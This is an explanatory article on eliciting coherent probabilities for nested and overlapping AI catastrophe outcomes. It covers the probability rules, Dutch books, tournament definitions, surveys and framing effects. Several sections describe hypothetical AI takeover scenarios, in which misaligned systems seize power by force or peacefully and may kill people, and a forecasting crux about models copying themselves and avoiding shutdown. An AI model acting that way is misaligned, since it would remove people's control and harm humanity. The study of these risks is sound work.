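# Eliciting coherent probabilities over overlapping AI catastrophe scenarios

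## Probability rules for nested and overlapping outcomes

Researchers who survey opinion on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) usually ask each person for the probabilities that AI will cause a global catastrophe, cause human extinction, and take control of the world away from people. Extinction is one form of global catastrophe, so the two outcomes are nested, and extinction cannot happen without a global catastrophe. A loss of control could happen with or without mass death, so those two overlap. The probability a person gives for one outcome therefore limits the probabilities they can consistently give for the others, and people often violate these limits without noticing.

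Elicitation is the procedure for getting probabilities from people, including the wording of the questions, their order and the form of the answers. One goal is a coherent set of probabilities. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) gives the standard definition: a list of probabilities for a list of events is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. The condition applies to the whole list, so a person who has given only one number from 0% to 100% cannot be incoherent, but each further answer about a related outcome could introduce an inconsistency.

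### Six cases

An invented forecast makes the rules easier to see. It concerns three outcomes by the year 2100:

- C is an AI-related global catastrophe, in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years.
- E is human extinction through AI. Assume that it always happens fast enough to count as C.
- D is a permanent loss of human control: AI systems run the world and people cannot take it back.

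Since E lies inside C, the three outcomes can combine in only six ways.

| Case | What happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| E with D | AI systems take over and everyone dies | 2% |
| E without D | Everyone dies with no AI in charge, for instance from a pathogen that people designed with AI help | 1% |
| C with D, but not E | A takeover kills more than 10% of humanity and some people survive | 2% |
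| C alone | An AI-related war or pandemic kills more than 10%, and the survivors keep control | 3% |
| D alone | AI systems take over without mass death | 4% |
| None | No catastrophe and no loss of control | 88% |

Exactly one of these cases must happen, which makes the list a partition. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, call such cases atoms, the finest outcomes that a set of events can tell apart. With the atoms in hand, every other probability is a matter of adding:

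- P(E) = 2% + 1% = 3%
- P(C) = 2% + 1% + 2% + 3% = 8%
- P(D) = 2% + 2% + 4% = 8%
- P(C and D) = 2% + 2% = 4%
- P(C or D) = 100% − 88% = 12%, where "or" means at least one of the two

The conditional probability P(E given C) is the share of catastrophe cases that end in extinction. Catastrophe accounts for 8 percentage points, and 3 of those are extinction, so P(E given C) is 3/8, or 37.5%. This forecaster therefore thinks that extinction is unlikely, but that an AI catastrophe, if one happened, would have more than a one-in-three chance of killing everyone.

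### The rules, each broken once

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) gives formulas for ten consistency conditions, which include most of the rules a forecaster of AI risk needs. All of the rules follow from the requirements that no atom has a negative probability and that the atoms' probabilities sum to 100%.

**A part cannot be likelier than the whole.** Extinction implies catastrophe, so P(E) can be at most P(C). Suppose the forecaster keeps C at 8% but raises E to 10%. A catastrophe with survivors would then need a probability of −2%. The rule also covers combinations. "C and D" is a part of C, so a vivid story in which AI systems seize power and then kill a billion people cannot be likelier than the plain statement that AI kills a billion people.

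**A later deadline cannot lower a cumulative probability.** This is the same rule applied to dates, since a catastrophe by 2050 is also a catastrophe by 2100. If the forecaster puts 5% on C by 2050, the 8% for 2100 leaves 3% for the fifty years between. An answer of 9% by 2050 would leave −1%, which is impossible. The risk within a period can fall over time, as it does here from 5% before 2050 to 3% in the next fifty years. People who think of the risk per period when the question asks for the cumulative probability will easily break the rule.

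**The probabilities in a partition add to 100%.** A forecaster who raises "none" from 88% to 90% without changing the other five cases has assigned a total of 102%. The rule applies only to partitions. Probabilities of 8%, 8% and 88% for "C", "D" and "neither" correctly add to 104%, because C and D overlap and the sum counts their shared 4% twice. Forcing these three answers to add to 100% would distort a sound forecast.

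**Inclusion-exclusion.** To get the probability of at least one of two outcomes, add their probabilities and take away the overlap:

P(C or D) = P(C) + P(D) − P(C and D) = 8% + 8% − 4% = 12%

A forecaster who gives 8% for C, 8% for D, 4% for "C and D" and 16% for "C or D" has forgotten to subtract the overlap. Simply adding the probabilities is correct when the outcomes cannot happen together, because the overlap is then zero. This is probably why the mistake is so easy to make.

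**The chain rule.** The probability that two things both happen is the probability of one, times the probability of the other given the one. Here P(C) × P(E given C) = 8% × 37.5% = 3%, which is P(E), since extinction always brings C with it. Longer chains work the same way, as long as each link is conditional on all the links before it:

P(D) × P(C given D) × P(E given C and D) = 8% × 50% × 50% = 2%

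That is the first row of the table. A forecaster who gives 8% for C and 3% for E but 60% for "E given C" breaks the rule, since 8% × 60% is 4.8%, which is more than 3%. A more common error is to multiply unconditional probabilities. P(C) × P(D) is 0.64%, less than a sixth of the 4% that the forecaster gives to both together. Multiplying this way is valid only if the two outcomes are independent, meaning that learning that one had happened would not change the probability of the other. Learning of a permanent AI takeover would surely change most people's estimate of the chance of mass death.

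**The law of total probability.** The overall probability of an outcome is the average of its conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely each condition is. If control is lost, catastrophe has a 50% chance. If control is kept, which has a probability of 92%, the chance is 4/92, or about 4.3%. Then:

P(C) = 50% × 8% + 4.35% × 92% = 4% + 4% = 8%

If the forecaster says that catastrophe would still have a 10% chance with humans in control, the weighted average becomes 4% + 9.2% = 13.2%, which doesn't match the stated 8%. No probability of D would make 8% fit, because a weighted average of 50% and 10% has to lie between them. This gives a quick check when nobody has asked how likely D is.

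**The Fréchet bounds.** Often a forecaster has given P(C) and P(D) and nothing about the overlap. The bounds, which carry the name of the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet, mark off what can still be true:

- P(C and D) is at least P(C) + P(D) − 100%, or zero if that is negative, and at most the smaller of P(C) and P(D).
- P(C or D) is at least the larger of the two, and at most their sum, or 100% if the sum is more.

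If takeover and catastrophe each have a probability of 8%, the probability of "both" can be anywhere from 0% to 8%, and the probability of "at least one" anywhere from 8% to 16%. "At least one" is 16% if the two never occur together, and 8% if neither ever occurs without the other. Answers of 6% or 20% for "C or D" are therefore outside the bounds. The lower limit on "both" rises above 0% when the two probabilities add up to more than 100%. For example, someone who gives 70% to a loss of control and 60% to a catastrophe is committed to at least 30% for the two together, even if they have never considered that scenario.

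If a survey reports a probability of 8% for each of two outcomes, C and D, the probability of at least one occurring could be anywhere from 8% to 16%. Only a further question, about the overlap or about one outcome given the other, can narrow this twofold range. Answers can also fall within the bounds and still be incoherent. For example, 16% for "C or D" and 4% for "C and D" are each within bounds, but they are inconsistent because a 4% overlap implies 12% for "C or D".

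### Why breaking a rule is a fault

Guesses about 2100 are rough, so it is not obvious why they should obey exact arithmetic. The classic answer is the Dutch book argument, which the British philosopher Frank Ramsey made in passing in the 1920s and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti made in *La prévision* (1937).

De Finetti treats a probability as a price. If a forecaster's probability for E is 10%, then $10 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if E happens, and the forecaster should be equally willing to buy or sell at that price. The forecaster who said 10% for E and 8% for C should therefore be willing to buy a ticket on E from a bettor for $10 and sell the bettor a ticket on C for $8. Together, these trades lose the forecaster at least $2 whatever happens.

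| Outcome by 2100 | Forecaster's result on E | Forecaster's result on C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | +$90 | −$92 | −$2 |
| Catastrophe with survivors | −$10 | −$92 | −$102 |
| No catastrophe | −$10 | +$8 | −$2 |

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money for one side in every possible outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the general theorem that if someone's betting prices break the axioms of probability, some combination of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. Kemeny and Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, that prices which obey the axioms allow no such combination. So for a finite list of events, prices are coherent exactly when they are safe from a Dutch book. Even small violations can be exploited. In one of Andrews and Sarkar's tests, a language model gave 40.00% to the event that a stock's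 return would fall in a certain band, 38.33% to the next band, and 81.67% to the two bands together. The combined figure exceeds the sum of the separate ones by about 3.3 percentage points, enough for a sure profit of 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

Read literally, the Dutch book argument has several problems. One is that nobody would be left to collect on a bet on extinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes a man in the UK who, during the solar eclipse of August 1999, placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world came to an end. The usual fix is to ask only what price a person regards as fair, with no money changing hands. But a person can also decline to bet, or never meet a bettor able to exploit them. And if a bettor took the opposite side of every bet, the incoherent forecaster would be sure to gain. So the problem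 with incoherence cannot simply be that it costs money.

Ramsey's own explanation holds up better. He wrote that someone who breaks the rules would make choices that depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him". The forecaster who gives E 10% and C 8% would judge a safeguard against extinction more likely to be needed than a safeguard against every AI catastrophe, extinction included. Anyone who set priorities by those two numbers would reach opposite conclusions depending on which description they looked up.

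### Coherent and wrong

The probability rules can't show which of two coherent forecasts is closer to the truth. Multiplying the probability of each of the five harmful cases by five, and giving the remaining 40% to "none", puts extinction at 15%, catastrophe and loss of control at 40% each, and "C or D" at 60%. Dividing the original five probabilities by a hundred instead, and again giving the rest to "none", puts extinction at 0.03% and "C or D" at 0.12%. Both new forecasts obey every rule and keep P(E given C) at 37.5%, but their probabilities of extinction differ by a factor of 500.

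Andrews and Sarkar give the extreme case of a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster is dogmatic and almost sure to be wrong, but perfectly coherent. *One Probability, Two Roles* (2026) formalizes this with one probability law for the forecaster's assessments and another for what happens. The two laws may be the same, but coherence alone does not establish this.

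A forecast that breaks a rule can still be close to correct. If the six-case numbers were right, a forecaster who matched them everywhere except for a 13% on "C or D" would be incoherent but very nearly correct, while the coherent pessimist with 40% for catastrophe would be too high by a factor of five. A theorem shows that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set scores better however events turn out, but a rival's coherent forecast may not be that set.

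Among language models, coherence and accuracy tend to go together. Andrews and Sarkar ranked fifteen models by coherence and by accuracy on next-day stock returns and found a rank correlation of 0.91, although the models differed about a hundredfold in incoherence and by only about a tenth in accuracy. Paleka and colleagues also found that more consistent forecasters were more accurate, but adjusting a model's forecasts to remove inconsistencies did not make them more accurate. This pattern would make sense if good judgement tends to produce coherent forecasts, since making forecasts coherent afterwards would not improve the judgement behind them. Both experiments used questions that resolved within days or months, and it is a guess that the pattern also holds for people making forecasts about 2100.

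### Incoherence, group figures and different questions

In the strict sense, probabilities are incoherent when one person holds them at the same time and they contradict one another. Published probabilities of AI catastrophe often look inconsistent, and readers tend to call all such conflicts incoherence, including those between different people or dates. A forecaster who gives 8% to C and 10% to E in the same sitting has made a mistake and can fix it by changing either number. If the 8% dates from last year and the 10% from today, the forecaster may have changed their mind.

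Survey reports mostly give group figures, such as the median answer to each question. For nested outcomes such as E and C, if the same people answered both questions and nobody put E above C, the median for E cannot be above the median for C. But medians can break a rule that involves three or more figures, such as the requirement that a three-way partition total 100%, even if every respondent followed it. And if different people answered the two questions, the median for E can be above the median for C even if nobody made a mistake. In such cases, researchers need the individual answers to tell whether a respondent reasoned badly.

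Some estimates also clash or agree only because people answered different questions. The campaign group PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* collects well-known people's estimates of p(doom), slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster. The entry for Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin refers specifically to an AI takeover (D) and gives no date. The entry for AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton refers to extinction (E) within the next 30 years if AI goes unregulated. Because the two estimates differ in outcome, time frame and conditions, a coherent person could hold both, whichever was larger. PauseAI warns that people on the list use different definitions and often leave out the time horizon.

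The six-case forecaster could honestly answer 3%, 8% or 12% when asked for a "p(doom)", depending on which outcome they took the term to mean. Two people with the same beliefs could therefore give answers that differ by a factor of four, and two people who both say 8% could mean different outcomes, one catastrophe and the other loss of control. Checking the answers against the probability rules would not reveal either mix-up, because the rules apply only once each number is matched to an outcome.

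## Defining the outcomes

To assign a probability to an outcome, a forecaster needs a definition precise enough for someone looking back from 2100 to tell whether the outcome happened. "AI wipes us out" is too vague because it doesn't specify how many people have to die, how fast, by when, or what role AI has to play.

### Turning a fear into a question

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to human survival. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, the main AI question was how likely AI was to wipe out humanity or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2030, 2050 or 2100. A companion question covered global catastrophe, with the same 10% threshold and five-year window as the six-case forecast.

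With the threshold of 5,000, a judge doesn't have to find out whether a few families survive on a remote island. The five-year window prevents ordinary deaths from reaching 10% on their own. A little under 1% of people die in a normal year, so without a window the total would pass 10% in under fifteen years even with no catastrophe. The deadline makes the probability cumulative, covering any time up to that date. The causal clause specifies the role AI must have played. A strict clause would require AI to be a proximate cause, one close to the deaths in the chain of events, while a looser one would require only that the deaths would not have happened without AI.

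Some cases remain borderline even so. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), which reports a follow-up study from 2023, defines a human as any biological creature who descends from the people of 2022 through live births, who could have viable offspring with them, or whom at least half of a hypothetical panel of 100 biology professors would identify as *Homo*. If everyone chose to become a digital being, the event would not count as a catastrophe, even though no biological humans would remain. Some of the forecasters expected people and AI to merge gradually, a case these rules do not cleanly settle.

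### Which definitions contain which

The table applies the main definitions to the invented six-case forecast, treating a remnant of fewer than 5,000 people as extinct.

| Outcome | What has to happen | Six-case forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction (2022 tournament) | Fewer than 5,000 people are alive | 3% |
| Global catastrophe (2022 tournament) | More than 10% of people die within five years | 8% |
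| Takeover | AI systems hold power and people cannot take it back | 8% |
| "Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" (AI Impacts surveys) | Either one | 9% |
| Existential catastrophe (2023 follow-up) | Extinction, or an economy or population that stays tiny for a million years | At least 3% |
| "p(doom)" | Whatever the speaker has in mind | 3% to 12% |

Any extinction by 2100 would also meet the death-toll condition for a global catastrophe. About fifteen five-year windows remain before 2100. If no more than 10% of people died in any of them, at least 0.9^15 of today's population, or about a fifth, would still be alive, even with no births. The population therefore can't fall to 5,000 by then unless more than 10% die in at least one window. With a deadline of 2200, an extinction caused by AI might not count as a global catastrophe, because of the causal clause. If AI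 somehow stopped people from having children, the last generation would die of old age, and a judge could blame AI for the extinction but not for the deaths.

The two definitions that sound most alike, extinction and existential catastrophe, overlap, but neither contains the other. If 4,000 survivors repopulated the Earth over ten thousand years, this would be an extinction under the tournament's definition but not an existential catastrophe under the follow-up study's. If 500,000 people survived and their descendants never recovered, it would be an existential catastrophe but not an extinction. Takeover overlaps with every other outcome in the table. The AI Impacts wording includes takeovers in which nobody dies, but excludes a war that kills half of humanity and leaves the survivors in charge. It also has no threshold for "severe".

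Published comparisons often conflate these outcomes. Hadshar compares the tournament's figures for an AI catastrophe with three earlier estimates: 14% by 2070 for power-seeking AI systems that cause more than $1 trillion of damage, 5% for a superintelligent AI that kills a billion people, and 3.99% for an AI failure that cuts the population by more than 10%. Her footnotes explain the differences, but a reader who looks only at the table sees three estimates of what appears to be the same outcome. She also notes that the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in six, for all risks combined, is for "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential" by 2120. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports the same figure as the probability of human extinction by 2100, a narrower outcome with an earlier deadline.

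Collections of "p(doom)" estimates, such as PauseAI's, mix outcomes in the same way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard way to calculate the figure. In September 2026, the Axios article *Here's how AI could kill us all* listed estimates from 10% to 99.99% without indicating which outcome each speaker meant.

### The adversarial collaboration

The 2023 follow-up is the most thorough attempt so far to make two camps forecast exactly the same AI catastrophe. It was an adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents carry out together after agreeing on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 22 people. The eleven "skeptics" had put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. Nine of them were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments, and two were domain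 experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the team expected each to put the risk above 10%. The team began its search for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read background material, argued on a private forum and questioned invited AI experts. Every two weeks, each participant also had a call with a member of the other camp, in which they summarized each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

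Concerned and skeptical participants all forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The team defined this as extinction or "unrecoverable collapse", meaning that world economic output stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars), or the population below 1 million, for at least a million continuous years, beginning before 2100. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% during the project, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and would shift their forecasts. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the forecasts of a typical pair from the two groups.

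The camps could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding those arguments explains little of the gap between them. Participants had more trouble absorbing the definition. One skeptic raised their forecast from 0.1% to 0.3%, partly after noticing that a collapse before 2100 would count even if extinction followed in 2120 or 2220. The skeptic then worked out that an economy below $1 trillion implied a fall of more than 99% and the death of roughly 85% of humanity, and lowered the forecast to 0.2%. A concerned participant went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to takeovers that people survive, at least at first. That participant may have feared AI as much as before, since some of the probability had moved to outcomes outside the definition.

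The team also asked about broader outcomes. The last two rows below combine extinction, a halving of the population, and average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| Outcome caused by AI | Concerned median | Skeptic median | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 20 |
| More than 60% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 | 31 |
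| Any of the combined bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27 |
| Any of the combined bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 |

Rosenberg and colleagues describe the camps' forecasts of 60% of people dying as closer than their forecasts of existential catastrophe. They are closer in ratio, but the gap in percentage points is wider by half. Of the changes in the table, only the longer horizon brought the camps closer on both measures.

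### Takeovers that the definition missed

After the study came out, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research objected that its definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. By default, he expects the economy to grow enormously after a takeover and whoever is in power to keep some people alive. In one of his scenarios, AI systems seize the world by force and kill hundreds of millions or billions of people, but output keeps rising and the population never drops below a million. In another, AI systems win legal rights, compete peacefully and end up owning nearly everything without killing anyone. Neither scenario would meet the study's definition, even though humanity loses its future in both.

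The study's team replied that they had first wanted something closer to Ord's definition. They could not find satisfactory tests for an "unrecoverable dystopia" or lost potential, and their advisers from the concerned side thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough. The team also pointed to the check in the table above, where the skeptics put the probability of a 60% death toll at 1% and the concerned group put it at 32%. This large gap showed that the dispute was about more than whether a few people would survive.

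The check answers only part of the objection. It can detect a takeover that kills five billion people, but not one that kills 500 million or one that is peaceful. The study's broader survey has the same gap. In one of its outcomes, powerful AI is in wide use, typical well-being is above 8 out of 10 and the population has not halved. A takeover by AI systems that kept people comfortable would count as this outcome, which looks like the best on the list. The concerned group's median probability for that outcome was 38%.

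The team asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the median answers were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics. But people could welcome displacement, for instance by choosing to defer to AI advisers. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that its definition of takeover might not match people's intuitions. Greenblatt suggested asking whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture people if they wanted to. He added that the systems must also be misaligned, meaning roughly that their aims are not what the people who built or appointed them intended. He regretted that the test had to be so complex.

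Greenblatt's own later essay, Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), shows how many decisions a careful definition requires. A takeover means that misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power, other than through deals with people that the AI systems largely honour. Death includes being rewired or uploaded against one's will, and extinction must follow within 300 years. Given a takeover, Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction at about 25%, which fits his earlier complaint that the study missed three-quarters of the problem. He also expects about 50% of people to die on average, but this average does not give the probability that deaths exceed a particular threshold. It is consistent with a 44% chance that nearly everyone dies and a 56% chance that a tenth do, and also with certainty that exactly half do.

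### One person, several dooms

Paul Christiano, who once led language-model alignment at OpenAI, told a podcast in 2023 that there was perhaps "a 50-50 chance of doom" soon after AI reached human level. As Fortune (2023) reported, he also gave a 10% to 20% chance of a takeover with most humans dead. Some listeners misread these figures, so he published a fuller list:

- AI takeover: 22%, made up of 15% for systems that people build and 7% for systems that those systems go on to build.
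- Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI: 20%, made up of 11% through takeover and 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war.
- Humanity irreversibly ruins its future within those ten years: 46%, made up of the 22%, the 9%, and a further 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia.

Because he gave the overlap between takeover and mass death, his numbers determine a partition.

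| Case | Probability |
|---|---|
| Takeover, and most people die | 11% |
| Takeover, and most people survive | 11% |
| No takeover, but most people die | 9% |
| Neither, but the future is ruined in some other way | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

The five cases add to 100%, and they determine every figure on his list except the split of the 22% into 15% and 7%. They imply a 50% chance that most people die if AI takes over, and a 31% chance of takeover or mass death. They also fit the podcast, since 46% is close to 50-50 and 11% is between 10% and 20%. Even so, one reader had thought Christiano's number for existential risk was closer to 20% than 50%.

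The figures fit together under two assumptions, which Christiano spelled out only when readers asked. The first is that the whole 9% counts towards the 46%, which treats mass death without takeover as if it were extinction. By "most" he meant more than half, but a war that killed 60% of humanity need not ruin the future for good, and he admitted that he had been imprecise. The second is that the 7% falls within the ten years. He had described it as a takeover "some day further down the line", but explained that nearly all of his takeover probability lay within that period. The ten years run from the arrival of powerful AI, so the list can't be compared with forecasts for 2100 without also guessing when powerful AI will arrive. He advised readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure.

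### When AI is the cause

Christiano's 20% includes some deaths he would not describe as "from AI", such as those that would occur if AI sped up technological change and some other invention then killed everyone. Other forecasters would attribute those deaths to AI, and this choice can matter as much as the severity threshold. In the six-case forecast, global catastrophe has a probability of 8%, which drops to 4% if only takeovers by AI systems count, and not pathogens or wars that people start with AI's help.

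Rosenberg and colleagues used a counterfactual test in their collaboration to decide whether AI had caused a catastrophe. AI would count as the cause if more than 80% of a panel believed the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developments after 2022. The panel would consist of researchers from the study's funder, half working on global health and half on long-term risks. For a related question about smaller disasters, the team added examples several weeks into the study. AI drones in the war in Ukraine would not count, because similar violence could plausibly have happened without them. A terrorist's bioweapon would count if AI had made it much more dangerous.

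AI can be a proximate cause of a catastrophe without being a counterfactual cause, as when AI systems launch the missiles in a nuclear war that the two sides would have fought anyway. It can also be a counterfactual cause without being a proximate one, as when an AI-generated forgery starts a war that soldiers fight with old weapons. Under the voting rule, the result would be "no" even if 70% of the panel blamed AI. After an extinction there would be no panel, so forecasters have to imagine how it would have voted.

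One skeptic, whom the study calls Blake, thought that an AI-made virus would probably count, as would a nuclear war that resulted from AI shifting the balance of power. Blake expected AI to be so widespread by 2100 that it was hard to imagine anything short of an asteroid strike killing 60% of humanity without AI playing a major part. If that is right, the causal clause excludes almost nothing, and a forecast of AI catastrophe is nearly the same as a forecast of catastrophe in general.

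### Two outcomes in one question

In a February 2026 survey, the organizers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees before the event for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The question combined two outcomes with "or" and did not specify a cause. Among the 59 respondents who agreed to publication, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and the nine at 70% or above helped raise the mean. Most attendees already worked on these risks, so the figures don't represent AI researchers in general.

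The question combined extinction with disempowerment, so the answers do not give a probability of extinction alone. Someone who answers 25% may put extinction anywhere from 0% to 25%. One respondent put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of disempowerment, but thought disempowerment might not make the future bad. Respondents also differed over what counts as disempowerment. One excluded a future in which the preferences humans would have on reflection still had a major influence, even if no present-day humans were around. Another asked how far most people control their time even now. The question did not mention AI, so a nuclear war that ended humanity would count even if AI played no part in it.

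Small additions to a compound question also make its results harder to compare across surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the AI Impacts wording for an audience at Harvard and added a parenthesis about "unimpeded" development. The audience's mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023. The paper lists the parenthesis as one possible reason for the difference, along with a self-selected audience, a different answer format and two more years of AI progress, but the data can't separate these explanations.

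### Writing the partition first

The remedy is to write a partition before asking any questions, and to build every question from its cases. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates recoverable catastrophe, irreversible collapse, permanent disempowerment and extinction, and puts gradual disempowerment without an acute catastrophe on its own branch. Turning such a list into a partition still requires deciding where a takeover that ends in extinction belongs, and adding a case for none of the above. The probability for each question is then the sum of the probabilities of its cases. In the six-case forecast, "extinction or disempowerment" covers four cases, and anyone who prefers another definition can add up different ones.

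The broader survey by Rosenberg and colleagues used eleven outcomes that were meant to be mutually exclusive. It separated extinction that people deliberately cause with AI, extinction that AI deliberately causes, and extinction by accident. The concerned group's median probabilities for these were 0.5%, 12% and 3%, and the skeptics' were 0.03%, 0.02% and 0.01%. Separating the outcomes showed that the two groups disagreed most about the last two.

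Asking for probabilities of eleven outcomes also caused problems. The team had to discard four of one skeptic's answers because of a wording mistake, and seven people left "other" blank even though their remaining answers didn't add to 100%. The medians for all eleven outcomes add to 91.5% for the concerned group and about 78% for the skeptics. Because medians need not total 100%, adding them doesn't reliably give a group's forecast for a combined outcome. For example, the concerned group's medians for the six bad outcomes add to 23.5%, but its median for "any of the six" was 35%.

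The list of cases also grows quickly. Splitting each of the five harmful cases in the six-case forecast by whether people directed the AI gives ten. Splitting those by three periods, ending in 2030, 2050 and 2100, gives thirty, plus the case in which nothing happens. The forecaster's 12% probability of harm would then average 0.4% per harmful case, and few people could justify answering 0.4% rather than 0.2%. A researcher can avoid most of this problem by writing out all thirty-one cases but asking for probabilities only of large groups, and splitting a group only when a definition in use includes some of its cases but not others.

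## How wording and lists change the answers

Even when an outcome is precisely defined, the probability a person gives for it depends on how the question describes it, which other outcomes appear beside it, and whether the answer is a percentage or a fraction. Psychologists explain this in several ways. Some explanations concern the description of the outcome or the list of options. In others, people reason soundly, but from a small, noisy sample of imagined cases. The explanations differ in which probability rules they predict people will break.

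### Detail that makes a story likelier

At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be completely suspended. The second scenario includes the first, so it cannot be more likely. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, and 0.14% for the suspension alone.

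Tversky and Kahneman described the experiment in *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) and called the error the conjunction fallacy, which means judging "A and B" more probable than A. They argued that people judge a scenario's probability partly by how well its events fit together, and the invasion supplies a reason for the break. A takeover story that ends in mass death can seem more probable than a bare forecast of mass death for the same reason.

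The analysts in Istanbul each saw only one description, so none of them contradicted themselves. In the best-known problem from the same paper, each person saw both options. The problem describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. Some of them may have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", which would make the answer reasonable. A respondent to an AI survey who sees "more than 10% of people die" next to "everyone dies" may likewise assume that the milder outcome excludes extinction.

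Fewer people made the error when they estimated counts instead of percentages. In a question about a health survey, 65% of respondents gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When others estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description, 25% gave a higher number for the men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack.

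### Naming the parts

In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler asked Stanford students for the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. The mean answer for natural causes was 58%. When students judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, the means were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add to 73%. Unnatural causes rose from 32% to 53% when students judged accidents, homicide and "other" separately. These results show the unpacking effect, in which people give an outcome a higher total probability when the question breaks it into named parts.

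Support theory holds that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events. Each description has a level of support, s, which reflects how much evidence it brings to mind, and the judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose "an AI-related global catastrophe" has a support of 8 and "no such catastrophe" has 92, so the judged probability is 8%. Now suppose the question describes the catastrophe as a war, an engineered pandemic, an AI takeover or anything else, with supports of 4, 4, 4 and 2. The total support for catastrophe is now 14, and the judged probability rises to 14/(14 + 92), or about 13%. The list has brought to mind routes to disaster that the short description did not, although the respondent has learned nothing new about AI.

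A higher total can be more accurate. More than nine in ten American deaths have natural causes, so listing specific causes brought the students' estimates closer to the truth for natural deaths and moved them further from it for unnatural ones.

The formula implies that the probabilities of an outcome and its opposite always add to 100%, but people sometimes break even this rule. Fox found that people, on average, judge familiar events and their opposites more likely than unfamiliar events and their opposites, because evidence for whatever is familiar comes to mind more easily. *The samplr package*, a 2026 overview of software for modelling human judgement, notes that unpacking can also lower estimates when a question names unlikely examples. A survey that illustrated "AI catastrophe" with far-fetched scenarios could therefore get lower estimates than one with no examples.

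### The pull towards equal shares

Someone who knows nothing about next week's weather might say 50% when asked whether Sunday will be hotter than any other day that week. Asked which day will be hottest, the same person might give Sunday one-seventh. Both questions concern the same event, but the first presents two possibilities and the second presents seven. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, call this effect partition dependence. They propose that people start by giving every listed option an equal probability, then adjust too little for what they know. In their five studies, people who knew more about the subject showed less of this bias, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed some.

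An earlier experiment, by Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich in 2003, shows that relevant information doesn't remove the bias. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) describes the experiment, in which 73 students learned that a company would offer jobs to 10 of 100 applicants. They then read part of a recommendation letter that called one applicant, K.T., cheerful, bright and hard-working but somewhat set in her ways. The median probability they gave for K.T. getting an offer was 40% when the wording suggested two possibilities, that she would get one or would not, and 23% when it compared her with the other applicants.

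Ding and Feldman repeated this and three of the other 2003 studies with 603 Americans. They found the bias in the job question and in questions about weather and sport, but not consistently in questions about the stock market. Espinosa (2025), in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, counted seven effects that were weaker than in 2003 but in the same direction, one that matched the original and two that did not differ from zero.

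Even a weak pull toward equal shares matters when the real probability is small. Suppose the six-case forecaster's real probability for any of the five harmful cases is 12%, and they give 90% weight to their real belief and 10% to an equal share for each option.

| Options on the page | Equal share for "some harm" | Stated probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, no harm | 50% | 15.8% |
| The six cases | 83.3% | 19.1% |
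| Thirty harmful cases and "none" | 96.8% | 20.5% |

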